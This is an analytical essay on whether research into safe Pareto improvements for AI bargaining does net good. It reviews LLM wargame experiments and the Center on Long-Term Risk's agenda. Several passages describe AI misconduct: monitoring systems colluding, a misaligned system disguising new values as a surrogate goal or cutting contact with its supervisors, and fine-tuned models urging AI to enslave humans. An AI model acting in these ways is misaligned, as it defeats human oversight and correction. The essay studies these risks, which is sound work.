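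The cooperative agents did only moderately worse than the deceptive and purely self-interested ones, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could sustain itself in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The purely self-interested agents took over in a more complicated game about collecting coins.

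This shows that cooperative agents can sometimes survive when others read their code, but the main experiments included no agents with hidden code, so we can't tell whether transparency helped the cooperative agents or their exploiters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied transparency and found that more of it increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though they used eight hand-written programs instead of language models. They regard that cooperation as a possible danger, since AI systems that are supposed to check each other could collude instead.

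None of these games lets an agent make a demand and threaten harm if refused, so they don't show whether transparency would help threats more than promises.

### Whether advice about conflict changes behaviour

The experiments so far describe how models behave in various situations. To find out how bargaining research affects that behavior, researchers would have to vary the information or tools the models have while keeping the situation the same.

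Elbaum and Panter come close to doing this. They ran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' wargame ten times under each of several conditions, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh the risks of its plans | 4.61 | 28% |
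| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Make the model's answers much less random | 3.33 | 48% |

The research summary had the smallest effect, a drop of half a point. Scores without it ranged from about 1 to 12, so with ten runs that drop could easily be chance. Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked far better and eliminated nuclear attacks, but that is closer to telling the model what to aim for than to teaching it something about conflict.

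The summary also covered only part of strategic research. It included warnings that adversaries may feel threatened by offensive weapons or misread a country's actions, but not why committing first can be an advantage or how to make a threat believable. A summary of Schelling on those subjects might have raised the scores.

Elbaum and Panter also did not compare the summary with 50 words on an unrelated subject. Touchent found that an instruction to reason in English can more than double the rate of nuclear launches, so any extra text might change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the text's content.

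The escalation score is also limited because a nation could do well on it by giving in to every demand. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether nations achieved their aims. Bargaining research would need separate figures for threats made, refused and carried out.

There is less evidence about commitment tools. Chupilkin's agents could send only non-binding messages. *CoopEval* lets agents propose and vote on contracts, or on mediators that act for them, but it uses social dilemmas, in which everybody gains from cooperation, so it can show whether models use these tools to cooperate but not whether they would use them to back up an ultimatum. The surrogate goal experiment changed how models respond to threats but had no threatener who could react.

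Baseline rates of escalation don't show whether what a model has read made it more or less likely to escalate. If a model makes nuclear threats in 20% of crises, reading about commitment could have raised that rate from 15%, or reading about peaceful settlements could have lowered it from 25%.

Every model has already encountered strategic theory. The models in Payne's study learned from human writing, including a large literature on nuclear strategy, and they reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of their games. Another introduction to Schelling would probably add little. Less familiar ideas, such as safe Pareto improvements, could have a larger effect, for better or worse.

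Baselines show how much room there is for change. In Payne's simulation, nuclear threats were already almost universal, so research could hardly have made them more common, but it could have affected how often they worked or what happened after a refusal. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, threats were rare enough that they could become much more common.

Chupilkin's 80 games per condition were enough to detect a fall of more than 20 percentage points, but detecting a five-point change would take about 1,500 per condition. The results might also hold only for the instructions used in the experiment. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining between companies in a supply chain, warns that its results describe models under one set of prompts rather than any built-in bargaining bias.

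The effect of the advice would also depend on who receives it. Elbaum and Panter gave it to all eight nations. If only one side in a dispute had read about commitment tactics, it might extract more from an opponent that didn't know them. If both sides had read about them, they might avoid a clash, or both might rush to commit. An experiment would need to test each combination, because the effects could be opposite.

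## Who gains when bargaining research is published and used

Researchers can decide what to publish but not who uses it. A paper on how AI systems bargain may help two of them avoid a fight, or help one extort the other. Benchmarks, training data and advice to AI companies raise the same problem.

DiGiovanni proposes aiming for differential progress, which means advancing a technology's cooperative uses more than its coercive ones. He applies the idea to commitments, which can secure a deal or back up an ultimatum.

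The aim is hard to meet because both uses draw on the same skills. To find a deal that a counterpart will accept, an AI system has to know what the counterpart wants, and it can use that knowledge to work out which threat the counterpart would fear most. A system that can explain its position persuasively can also mislead. The table shows how four kinds of research output could serve each use.

| Output | Cooperative use | Coercive use |
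|---|---|---|
| Theory of SPIs | Parties learn to make failed deals less harmful | A party learns that it may be able to demand more at less risk |
| Tests of how models respond to threats | Developers correct models that give in too easily | Threateners learn which threats work |
| Tools for verifying commitments | Promises become easier to believe | Ultimatums become easier to believe |
| Training data about SPIs | Models suggest SPIs to their users | Models learn how to exploit parties that use SPIs |

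Publishing the theory of SPIs is fairly low-risk because it contains little advice on making a threat frightening or believable, and a threatener gains from it mainly when the target uses SPIs. Publishing tests of how models respond to threats is riskier because they can help threateners as well as defenders. An extortionist would gain little from the average concession rates in the surrogate goal experiment, but a lot from a public list of the exact wordings that made a current model give in.

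Differential progress is also only a relative standard. Research could lead to twice as many extra acts of cooperation as of coercion and still do harm on balance, if each act of coercion did more than twice the damage that each act of cooperation prevented.

### Ideas that only one side has heard of

Most SPIs work only if both parties know about them, but a single party can raise its demands in the hope that any conflict will be mild. Suppose AI systems meet at random, and each has the same chance of knowing about SPIs.

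| Share of systems that know about SPIs | Both parties know | Only one party knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% |

When one system in ten knows about SPIs, there are 18 mismatched pairs, in which only one party knows, for every pair that could use an SPI. When nine in ten know, there are more than four pairs that could use an SPI for every mismatched one. Most mismatched pairs may do no harm, since the informed party may realise that the other has never heard of SPIs and bargain as usual. But telling only a few developers about SPIs isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

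Secrecy also hinders cooperation more than coercion. A surrogate goal deflects threats only if threateners know what it is, and a renegotiation program needs a counterpart that recognises it. Someone planning extortion doesn't need the target to have read the same research. Publishing the basic theory therefore seems easier to defend than publishing a detailed record of which threats work on which models.

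### Price wars, gangs and misaligned AI systems

Critics also worry that SPIs could empower bad actors. An SPI makes conflict less harmful to the parties involved, and outsiders sometimes benefit from the conflict.

Price competition is the clearest case in which an SPI can hurt outsiders. Suppose a price war would cost each of two supermarkets $3 million and save their customers $7 million. The supermarkets could agree to simulate the price war and let the simulated winner have the disputed market. Each would save $3 million whatever strategy it had brought to the dispute, so the agreement is an SPI for them, but their customers would lose $7 million. The agreement would also break antitrust law in most countries, which may be one reason companies don't seem to use SPIs. By contrast, an agreement to avoid smear campaigns could leave everybody better off.

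Two criminal gangs could use SPIs in the same way. If they replaced their fights with mock fights, fewer gang members and bystanders would die, but both gangs would have more strength left to use against their victims.

Misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, would benefit too. DiGiovanni wants AI assistants to take over some SPI research, and he isn't very concerned that misaligned assistants would sabotage it, because SPIs are designed to make every party better off. But a misaligned system that avoids a war through an SPI also keeps the resources it would have lost in the war. Avoiding the war is probably still worthwhile if the system's ordinary projects cause no suffering, but if they involve suffering on a large scale, the SPI may do more harm than good.

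Anything that helps parties cooperate can help them cooperate against somebody else, so this concern is neither new nor specific to SPIs. But that shows only that SPIs are no worse than other research on cooperation. SPIs also tend to be most useful in disputes that involve blackmail, so bad actors are typical users of them.

A stronger reply is that the threatener can gain very little. In the advertising example, with a well-calibrated surrogate goal, the rival made only about 2% more from its threat and the business owner was spared every smear campaign, so nearly all the benefit went to the owner. This reassurance doesn't extend to bilateral SPIs when both parties are dangerous to outsiders. Nobody has yet designed an SPI that weakens extortion without also weakening useful penalties, such as those behind taxes and policing.

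### What would happen without the research

The case for SPI research also depends on what AI systems would do without it. DiGiovanni agrees that systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs anyway, though he adds that this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". In his plans for 2027, published in November 2026, he says that these systems will most likely be better placed to implement SPIs than the Center on Long-Term Risk is, partly because they will be better at making commitments. On this view, researchers mainly need to prevent lock-out, his term for people or early AI systems ruling out SPIs first, rather than build SPIs for future AI systems.

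Greater intelligence might not be enough to prevent lock-out. DiGiovanni finds it unclear whether general progress in AI will lead to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He also cites an argument that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. An agent uses its current way of making decisions to judge any proposed change to it, so it may see nothing to fix. The attitudes of early systems, or of the people who trained them, could therefore affect whether much later systems want to use SPIs.

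Even if nobody locks SPIs out, AI systems might adopt them too late, after a conflict has started. Research that led AI systems to adopt SPIs sooner could help even if they would eventually have discovered SPIs themselves. The agenda puts less emphasis on this benefit because asking companies to prioritise SPIs is more controversial than asking them to keep the option open.

Using SPIs well may depend on details of an agent's design that nobody would think about without having studied SPIs, such as whether the agent sets its demands before or after it adopts a surrogate goal. This is a reason to study SPIs directly, as well as the foundations of decision theory and game theory. A sceptic might favour working only on the foundations, on the grounds that AI systems that get them right will find SPIs or something better, and that adding SPIs by hand won't save systems that get them wrong.

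The more likely AI systems are to use SPIs by default, the less good the research can do. Suppose that without any research they would use SPIs in 80 out of 100 dangerous disputes, and that the research leads them to use SPIs in a quarter of the other 20, or five more disputes. If they would have used SPIs in 95 anyway, the same research would lead them to use SPIs in only about one more.

The harm may shrink too, depending on how it comes about. If AI systems would have discovered SPIs on their own, they would also have discovered that a milder conflict makes it less risky to demand more. A paper that points this out adds little in the long run, though it may lead to the discovery earlier, when AI systems are less capable and few counterparts use SPIs. The same is true of papers that point out the advantage of committing first.

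Harm from changing an AI system doesn't shrink in this way. When a company trains its model to reason differently about commitments, the change applies in every dispute, including those where the model would have used an SPI anyway. Suppose a clumsy change to training stops AI systems from using SPIs in 3% of the disputes where they otherwise would have. The table combines this loss with the gain from the same work.

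| Disputes with an SPI by default | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.0 | 2.4 | +2.6 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| 95 | 1.3 | 2.9 | −1.6 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why expecting AI systems to use SPIs by default weakens the case for intervening. Someone who is 95% confident that they will should set a very high standard for any change to training, even if they are happy for others to study and publish the theory.

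### When a developer forbids changes of values

The agenda's main example of lock-out by a developer is the rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. Suppose a war between AI systems kills every human, and one company's system survives with its values intact.

Another surviving system demands resources from the company's system and threatens to create large numbers of suffering minds if it refuses. The threat has some force because the company's system cares about suffering. It could protect itself by adopting a surrogate goal, but the rule requires a human to approve this, and no humans are left. Its original values therefore remain exposed to the threat. If it refuses and the other system carries out the threat, the result may be the kind of suffering the research is meant to prevent.

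DiGiovanni's proposed exception would let the system adopt a surrogate goal without approval if it had no way to reach a human. The exception is narrow, but the system itself would judge whether it applied. A system that wanted different values for other reasons could describe the new ones as a surrogate goal. It would also have a motive to lose contact with its supervisors, or to conclude too quickly that it had. Even an honest system could misjudge its situation during an ordinary communications failure, and another system could cause such a failure deliberately. Since a surrogate goal has to matter to the system about as much as its original goal, an error could leave it with a very strong preference that no human had approved.

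The exception would also rarely be useful. It helps only if a war removes all human supervisors, the company's system survives, somebody threatens it afterwards, and a surrogate goal would still work. But the loosened safeguard would be present in every copy of the system from the day the company released it, so a tiny chance of misuse per copy could outweigh a large benefit in the rare case the exception is meant for.

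The last of those conditions is doubtful on the agenda's own terms, because surrogate goals may have to be adopted before any other bargaining commitments. A system that has just fought a war has probably made many commitments already, so counterparts might have good reason to distrust a surrogate goal adopted once the exception applied.

The developers could keep the option open in less risky ways. They could choose a surrogate goal in advance, test it, and approve it for use if the system loses contact with humans. The system would then have to judge only whether it had lost contact, and it couldn't pass off some other change as a surrogate goal. Or they could give it the surrogate goal from the start, which fits the advice about timing and needs no exception, though any side effects would begin immediately.

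The developers may not need to let a system change its values. DiGiovanni's concession-equivalent policy lets an agent respond to surrogate threats as if they were real without broadly changing its preferences, and renegotiation doesn't change them either. A ban on new values would leave both options open, provided the system could still bind itself to a way of bargaining. The ban would still matter if counterparts found a changed goal easier to verify than a policy, which the agenda leaves open. A ban on making binding commitments without human approval would rule out far more SPIs than a ban on changing values.

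### How far the precautions go

The Center on Long-Term Risk knows that its work could backfire. In its annual review for 2025, it said it better understood when attempts to promote SPIs "might actually undermine SPIs". It also described separate research on how to tell whether its projects will reduce s-risks or make things worse.

Outside advice has already made the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans more cautious. In February 2026, the center held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) more likely. The center says people from outside the organisation stressed the need to clear up conceptual confusion and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. It included both suggestions in its April agenda.

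It therefore concentrates on narrow failures, such as a model misunderstanding the definition of an SPI or recommending an irreversible commitment without looking into alternatives. DiGiovanni prefers this to changing how models bargain in general, because interventions against lock-out could have large side effects. According to the version of the agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk posted on a forum, they might, for example, "excessively delay commitments that would actually support SPIs". A model that had learned to distrust irreversible commitments might put off adopting a surrogate goal until a counterpart had already made its demands, which would be another kind of lock-out.

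Looking for narrow failures is a good safeguard while researchers are only testing models. It offers less protection once a company trains a model to correct those failures, because narrow training can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk has seen this in its work on other subjects. Researchers from the center and elsewhere fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and some then gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Misaligned responses appeared in as many as half of cases. In another experiment the center lists, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average after training on data that expressed only unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

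The results of both experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects on a model, though neither experiment involved bargaining, and examples of careful reasoning about SPIs may well be harmless. A company that trained a model on SPIs would need to check how often the model threatens, concedes and refuses in disputes unrelated to SPIs. The agenda also suggests giving the model a document about SPIs when it needs one, which carries less risk because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

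The center is taking a different precaution with its benchmark for SPI research. The benchmark will test whether models can, for example, find mistakes in arguments about SPIs, separate strong objections from weak ones and reproduce the center's unpublished results. For now, the center plans to use it internally and not offer it to AI companies as a training target. It says it worries that the benchmark could advance general conceptual reasoning, which has many uses besides SPIs.

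Keeping the benchmark private also stops models from learning the answers in advance. But it does little to prevent coercion, because the tasks are about understanding SPIs and would be of limited use to an extortionist. The drawback is that companies can't use the benchmark to improve their models' reasoning about SPIs, and outsiders can't check whether it measures what it should. Access to the tests for commitments that rule out SPIs is similarly restricted. The guide to them is public, but the code is in a private repository that collaborators can ask to join.

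The agenda also includes a plan to build support among AI companies' technical staff for keeping SPIs possible, without pushing for "expensive or far-reaching changes to AI training". The suggested measures include a checklist of warning signs that people and AI systems could consult before making a commitment, and adding good material about SPIs to training data.

Companies can more easily accept requests that take little effort, and little is lost if the theory behind them turns out to be wrong. But easy measures can still be dangerous. The exception to the ban on changing values is a single clause, yet it would loosen a central safeguard. Adding a few documents to training data takes almost no work, but they could influence every copy of a model, and the company couldn't easily remove them. A checklist is safer because people can correct it when they find a mistake, but it may not help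 much. DiGiovanni acknowledges that most of the risk might come from commitment races, which a checklist can't easily stop, or from mistakes that people and AI systems would avoid just by knowing more about SPIs.

These precautions do little to control how the ideas spread. In August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk ran a four-week online course on SPIs, open to applicants with no experience of its research. The course is reasonable if the main danger comes from changing AI systems and not from publishing theory, but it would be harder to justify if learning about SPIs made people or AI systems bargain more aggressively. Nobody has tested whether it does.

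Outsiders also can't judge how well the Center on Long-Term Risk has studied the ways its work could backfire. The center says that much of its research on when to intervene is not public. Secrecy may be justified, since an account of how to undermine SPIs could help somebody do it. But an AI company that receives a request from the center will also need to see the arguments against that request. The center planned to hire one researcher for this work in 2026, so few people may be available to look for problems.

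The Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2027 increase the pressure to act. DiGiovanni wants AI systems that the center can influence to use SPIs, and the agents they bargain with to be willing to take part. He thinks the danger of lock-out is greater if leading AI companies pay little attention to SPIs, or if AI systems don't become especially good at reasoning about them. Both are arguments for more outreach and perhaps for more training on SPIs, though the side effects of training are the hardest to predict. The plans aren't final, and the center says it wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed as experts commented on them.

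## Estimating whether the net effect is good or bad

Research on bargaining could make executed threats less harmful but also more common. The following model combines the two effects. It is only illustrative, and it needs three numbers:

- **d** is the share of harm that a surrogate goal or other SPI removes where it operates.
- **q** is the share of executed threats where it doesn't operate because the counterpart doesn't take part.
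- **m** is the factor by which executed threats multiply because people or AI systems behave differently.

If the harm was 1 before, it becomes

**m × (1 − d(1 − q)).**

Of the four factors in the earlier identity, m covers the number of threats, refusals and follow-through, and the rest of the formula covers severity. The work backfires if m is greater than 1/(1 − d(1 − q)).

| Harm removed where the SPI operates (d) | Executed threats it doesn't reach (q) | Break-even m |
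|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 5 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.04 |

A powerful SPI that everyone uses could do good even if executed threats became four times as common, but a weak one that few counterparts use would do harm if executed threats became 5% more common.

The formula fits the earlier example of an agent that raised its demand from 50 to 60. Its negotiations then failed three times as often, so m is 3. If the mock conflict is harmless, d is 1. When 60% of counterparts used the SPI, q is 0.4, so the formula gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which matches the rise in real conflict from 10% to 12%.

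### What the model leaves out

A single m does not distinguish between counterparts who take part and those who don't. Suppose d is 0.8 and q is 0.5. If only participants' behaviour changed, their executed threats would have to increase fivefold to cancel the benefit. If only non-participants' behaviour changed, an increase by a factor of 1.8 would be enough, because each of their threats still does its full harm. Foreknowledge independence would help most among non-participants.

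The parties who refuse to take part may also make the worst threats. If 20% of executed threats are theirs, and each of those threats does three times as much harm as one executed by anyone else, they cause 43% of the harm. With d at 0.8, this lowers the break-even m from 2.8 to 1.8.

The model leaves out concessions, so in the example with two rivals, its formula counts the cheap surrogate goal as a complete success even though the agent gave up its market twice as often.

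The model also can't describe harm that starts from zero. In the caravan example, the share of ambushes that ended in bloodshed rose from zero to 40%, and no value of m can represent that change.

Finally, the model compares using an SPI with not using one. If AI systems would have used one anyway, the research is responsible for only part of the difference.

### Choosing a range for each number

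Nobody has measured d, q or m for AI systems that bargain for real, so any range has to rest mostly on theory.

For a surrogate goal, d depends mainly on the share of threats the goal deflects, which ranged from half to nearly all in the worked version of Baumann's model. For renegotiation, d depends on how much better full concession is than conflict. For outsiders, d could be negative.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, which suggests a low q. But he doesn't give a probability, and some agents may have reasons to refuse them.

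Agents that satisfied foreknowledge independence might keep m close to 1, and m could fall below 1 if research taught AI systems to avoid reckless commitments. If targets already refuse one threat in five, targets that refused every threat would multiply executed threats by at most five, unless threateners also made more threats or followed through more often.

Suppose someone estimates that d is between 0.5 and 0.9, q between 0.1 and 0.5, and m between 1 and 3. The most favourable combination reduces harm by 81% and the least favourable increases it by 125%, so the net effect could be good or bad.

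The numbers may also depend on one another. A high m would tend to raise q, because counterparts may refuse an SPI that encourages higher demands. With d at 0.8, m at 1.2 and q at 0.2, harm would fall by 57%. If m were instead 2 and this raised q to 0.6, harm would rise by 36%.

Within these ranges, m is the most useful number to measure. If m is below 1.33, harm falls whatever d and q are. Knowing only d, or only q, would never be enough to show whether harm rises or falls.

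### Acting on a best guess

A decision based on expected harm may depend on arbitrary choices, even if we use the probabilities that seem most reasonable. If d, q and m are independent and every value in the ranges above is equally likely, expected harm rises by 2%. If m is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be below 1.73 as above, expected harm falls by 7%. There is no obvious reason to prefer one scale to the other.

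*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any plausible imprecision would undermine the case for focusing on the far future. They think, for example, that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. But that claim is about AI risk in general, and it is harder to be so confident about SPI research, where a specific mechanism could reverse the effect.

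DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, responds to several other defences of best guesses. One is that people have to choose something anyway, but he replies that this doesn't give them a reason to choose one option over another. Another is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. He answers that discovering a new effect should change what we expect from the undiscovered ones, so we have no reason to assume they balance exactly. For instance, someone who learns about moral hazard might start to suspect that SPIs have other hidden downsides.

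*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) argues on pragmatic grounds for setting aside unknown effects and preferring simple, robust arguments. That rule doesn't clearly favour SPI research, because there are simple arguments for and against that research. Less destructive conflict is better, but people take more risks when failure harms them less.

### Imprecise probabilities

Another approach is to accept that the evidence doesn't support any single probability. Kollin and colleagues represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence. One option is better than another if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set and higher under at least one. If one option has the higher expected value under some functions and the lower under others, the person is clueless about the choice.

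An example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen illustrates this. A donor can pay for malaria nets or grant a wish to a critically ill child. The nets are worth 10 to a child they protect, and the wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets, since saving lives might affect population growth.

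Granting the wish has an expected value of 6, and the nets have one between −60 and 15. Since 6 falls within that range, neither option is better. They aren't equally good either, because a small improvement to one would break a tie. If the nets were worth 11 to the child instead of 10, their range would shift to between −59 and 16, which still includes 6. The SPI model has the same structure, with harm of 1 if nobody uses an SPI and between 0.19 and 2.25 if they do.

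DiGiovanni thinks that this problem affects every attempt to do the most good for everyone, however distant. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer an action on these grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
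3. Our understanding is in fact that coarse.

The conclusion doesn't favor stopping SPI research over continuing it. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences.

DiGiovanni also wrote the SPI agenda, which says that making SPIs more likely "seems promising overall". The Center on Long-Term Risk says it wants interventions that "look net-positive even after accounting for our deep uncertainty". Anyone who accepts the cluelessness argument would need to explain why SPI research is an exception, or justify the research in some other way.

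In August 2026, a competition invited people to attack the argument. It received 76 essays, but according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), none significantly changed the judges' minds. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even a clueless person can rule out some options. Suppose one policy leads to a harm of 50 in one scenario and 150 in another, a second policy does the reverse, and a compromise leads to 105 in both. Tossing a coin between the first two policies gives an expected harm of 100 whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, so the compromise is never the best option. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked Thornley's argument but replied that being best under one probability function is very weak support for an action that may be terrible under others.

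Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with one that comes in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half their combined width. A result of 1 means the ranges only just touch. In the SPI model, the measure gives 0.21 against using the SPI, but if the highest plausible m is 2 instead of 3, it gives 0.24 in favour. Clifton objected that the boundaries of such ranges are "hopelessly fuzzy", and in this model moving one boundary reverses the verdict.

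### Bracketing what we are clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing as a way to act despite cluelessness. The donor knows that the nets are better for the child they protect, that the wish is better for the sick child, and that the first benefit is larger. She is clueless only about the effects on future generations. If she sets those effects aside, she should buy the nets.

Bracketing has two versions. The bottom-up version sets aside each individual for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. The top-down version uses the largest groups whose total welfare can be compared, and ranks an option higher if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one. Both recommend the nets, but they give different answers in the following case, where nobody knows anything about the probability of either scenario.

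| | Persons 1, 2 and 3 in scenario X | Persons 1, 2 and 3 in scenario Y | Total in either scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| **Option B** | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

It is unclear which option is better for person 2 or person 3, so under the bottom-up version we consider only person 1 and choose A. But B has a higher total in both scenarios. Under the top-down version we can compare the totals for all three people, so we choose B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

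*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry that shared second place in the competition, defends the bottom-up version. According to Aldred and Tremlett, it argues that our reasons to help come from individuals. On this view, only person 1 has a clear complaint about either option, so a higher total shouldn't override that complaint.

The main objection to both versions is that they can rank options in a circle:

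| | Person 1 | Person 2 in scenario X | Person 2 in scenario Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| **Option B** | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| **Option C** | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for person 2, or whether B or C is. Bracketing therefore considers only person 1 in these comparisons, and ranks A above B and B above C. But C is better than A for person 2 in both scenarios, by enough to outweigh person 1's loss, so bracketing ranks C above A.

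A circular ranking could lead someone to give up value for nothing. She might exchange A for a slightly worse version of A because she foresees that keeping A would lead her to B, which she ranks even lower. Kollin and colleagues reply that she should compare whole plans and first discard any that are worse in total than another plan under every probability function. Accepting the worse A is such a plan, since she could have ended up with C. She should then use bracketing to choose among the remaining plans.

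They admit that their method may not recommend gathering information that would show which option is better for people it currently sets aside. This seriously limits the method's use for judging SPI research, because much of that research aims to provide such information.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term work, since we usually know less about effects on the far future. Some philosophers reply that we can predict the consequences of events that would determine the future's course, such as human extinction. Kollin and colleagues answer that we may still be clueless about whether our actions make those events more likely. For example, drawing attention to a catastrophic risk can alert bad actors to new ways of causing harm, and research on commitment races might do the same.

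Bracketing may support near-term work less clearly than it seems to. A donation for malaria nets, for example, will probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Aldred and Tremlett quote DiGiovanni, a co-author of the bracketing paper, as pessimistic that people will be able to use its best-motivated versions to decide what to do. In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding suggests another basis for reducing suffering, giving some weight to moral views that adjust the scope of the consequences that count.

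Efforts to relieve present suffering are easier to check than efforts to prevent AI conflict. A charity can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without nets, and change its approach if the nets don't work. Nobody could easily observe that an SPI had prevented a war between AI systems. This is a reason to trust estimates of the nets' immediate benefits more, but it doesn't make those benefits more important, and the nets' long-term effects are uncertain too.

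### The case for continuing

Part of DiGiovanni's case for trying to make SPIs more likely is that the conflicts they could prevent would be very bad. Large stakes are a good reason to take the subject seriously, but they aren't evidence that the work helps, because the harm from getting it wrong grows in proportion to the stakes.

The case for a good net effect is stronger for narrow interventions than for changes to training. If giving a model an accurate document about SPIs barely changes how it bargains in other disputes, m should stay below 1.33, and the net effect is good throughout the ranges above.

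Research can also be valuable by revealing whether an SPI does more good than harm. Suppose the harm is 100 without an SPI and would be either 50 or 150 with one. A test gives the right answer 80% of the time, and developers adopt the SPI only if the test indicates that it helps. The table shows the expected harm for three probabilities that the SPI helps.

| Chance that the SPI helps | Never use it | Use it untested | Test it first |
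|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 120 | 95 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| 70% | 100 | 80 | 75 |

Someone who thinks the chance is anywhere between 30% and 70% can't say whether using the SPI untested is better than never using it. But testing it first is better than either option at every probability in that range, so testing can be the right choice even for someone who is clueless about the SPI itself.

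This result depends on the test doing little harm. At either end of the range, testing first reduces expected harm by only 5 compared with the best alternative. If publishing the experiment taught threateners enough to add more than 5 to expected harm, testing would no longer be better under every probability. Someone who is clueless about the side effects of research in general could also be clueless about those of the test.

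We may also learn little about later AI systems from testing today's language models. DiGiovanni plans to put more effort into theory and AI-assisted research if the tests are less informative than he hopes. Testing is valuable only if a bad result would change what people do, so it would help to decide beforehand how large an increase in threats or refusals would be reason to stop promoting an SPI.
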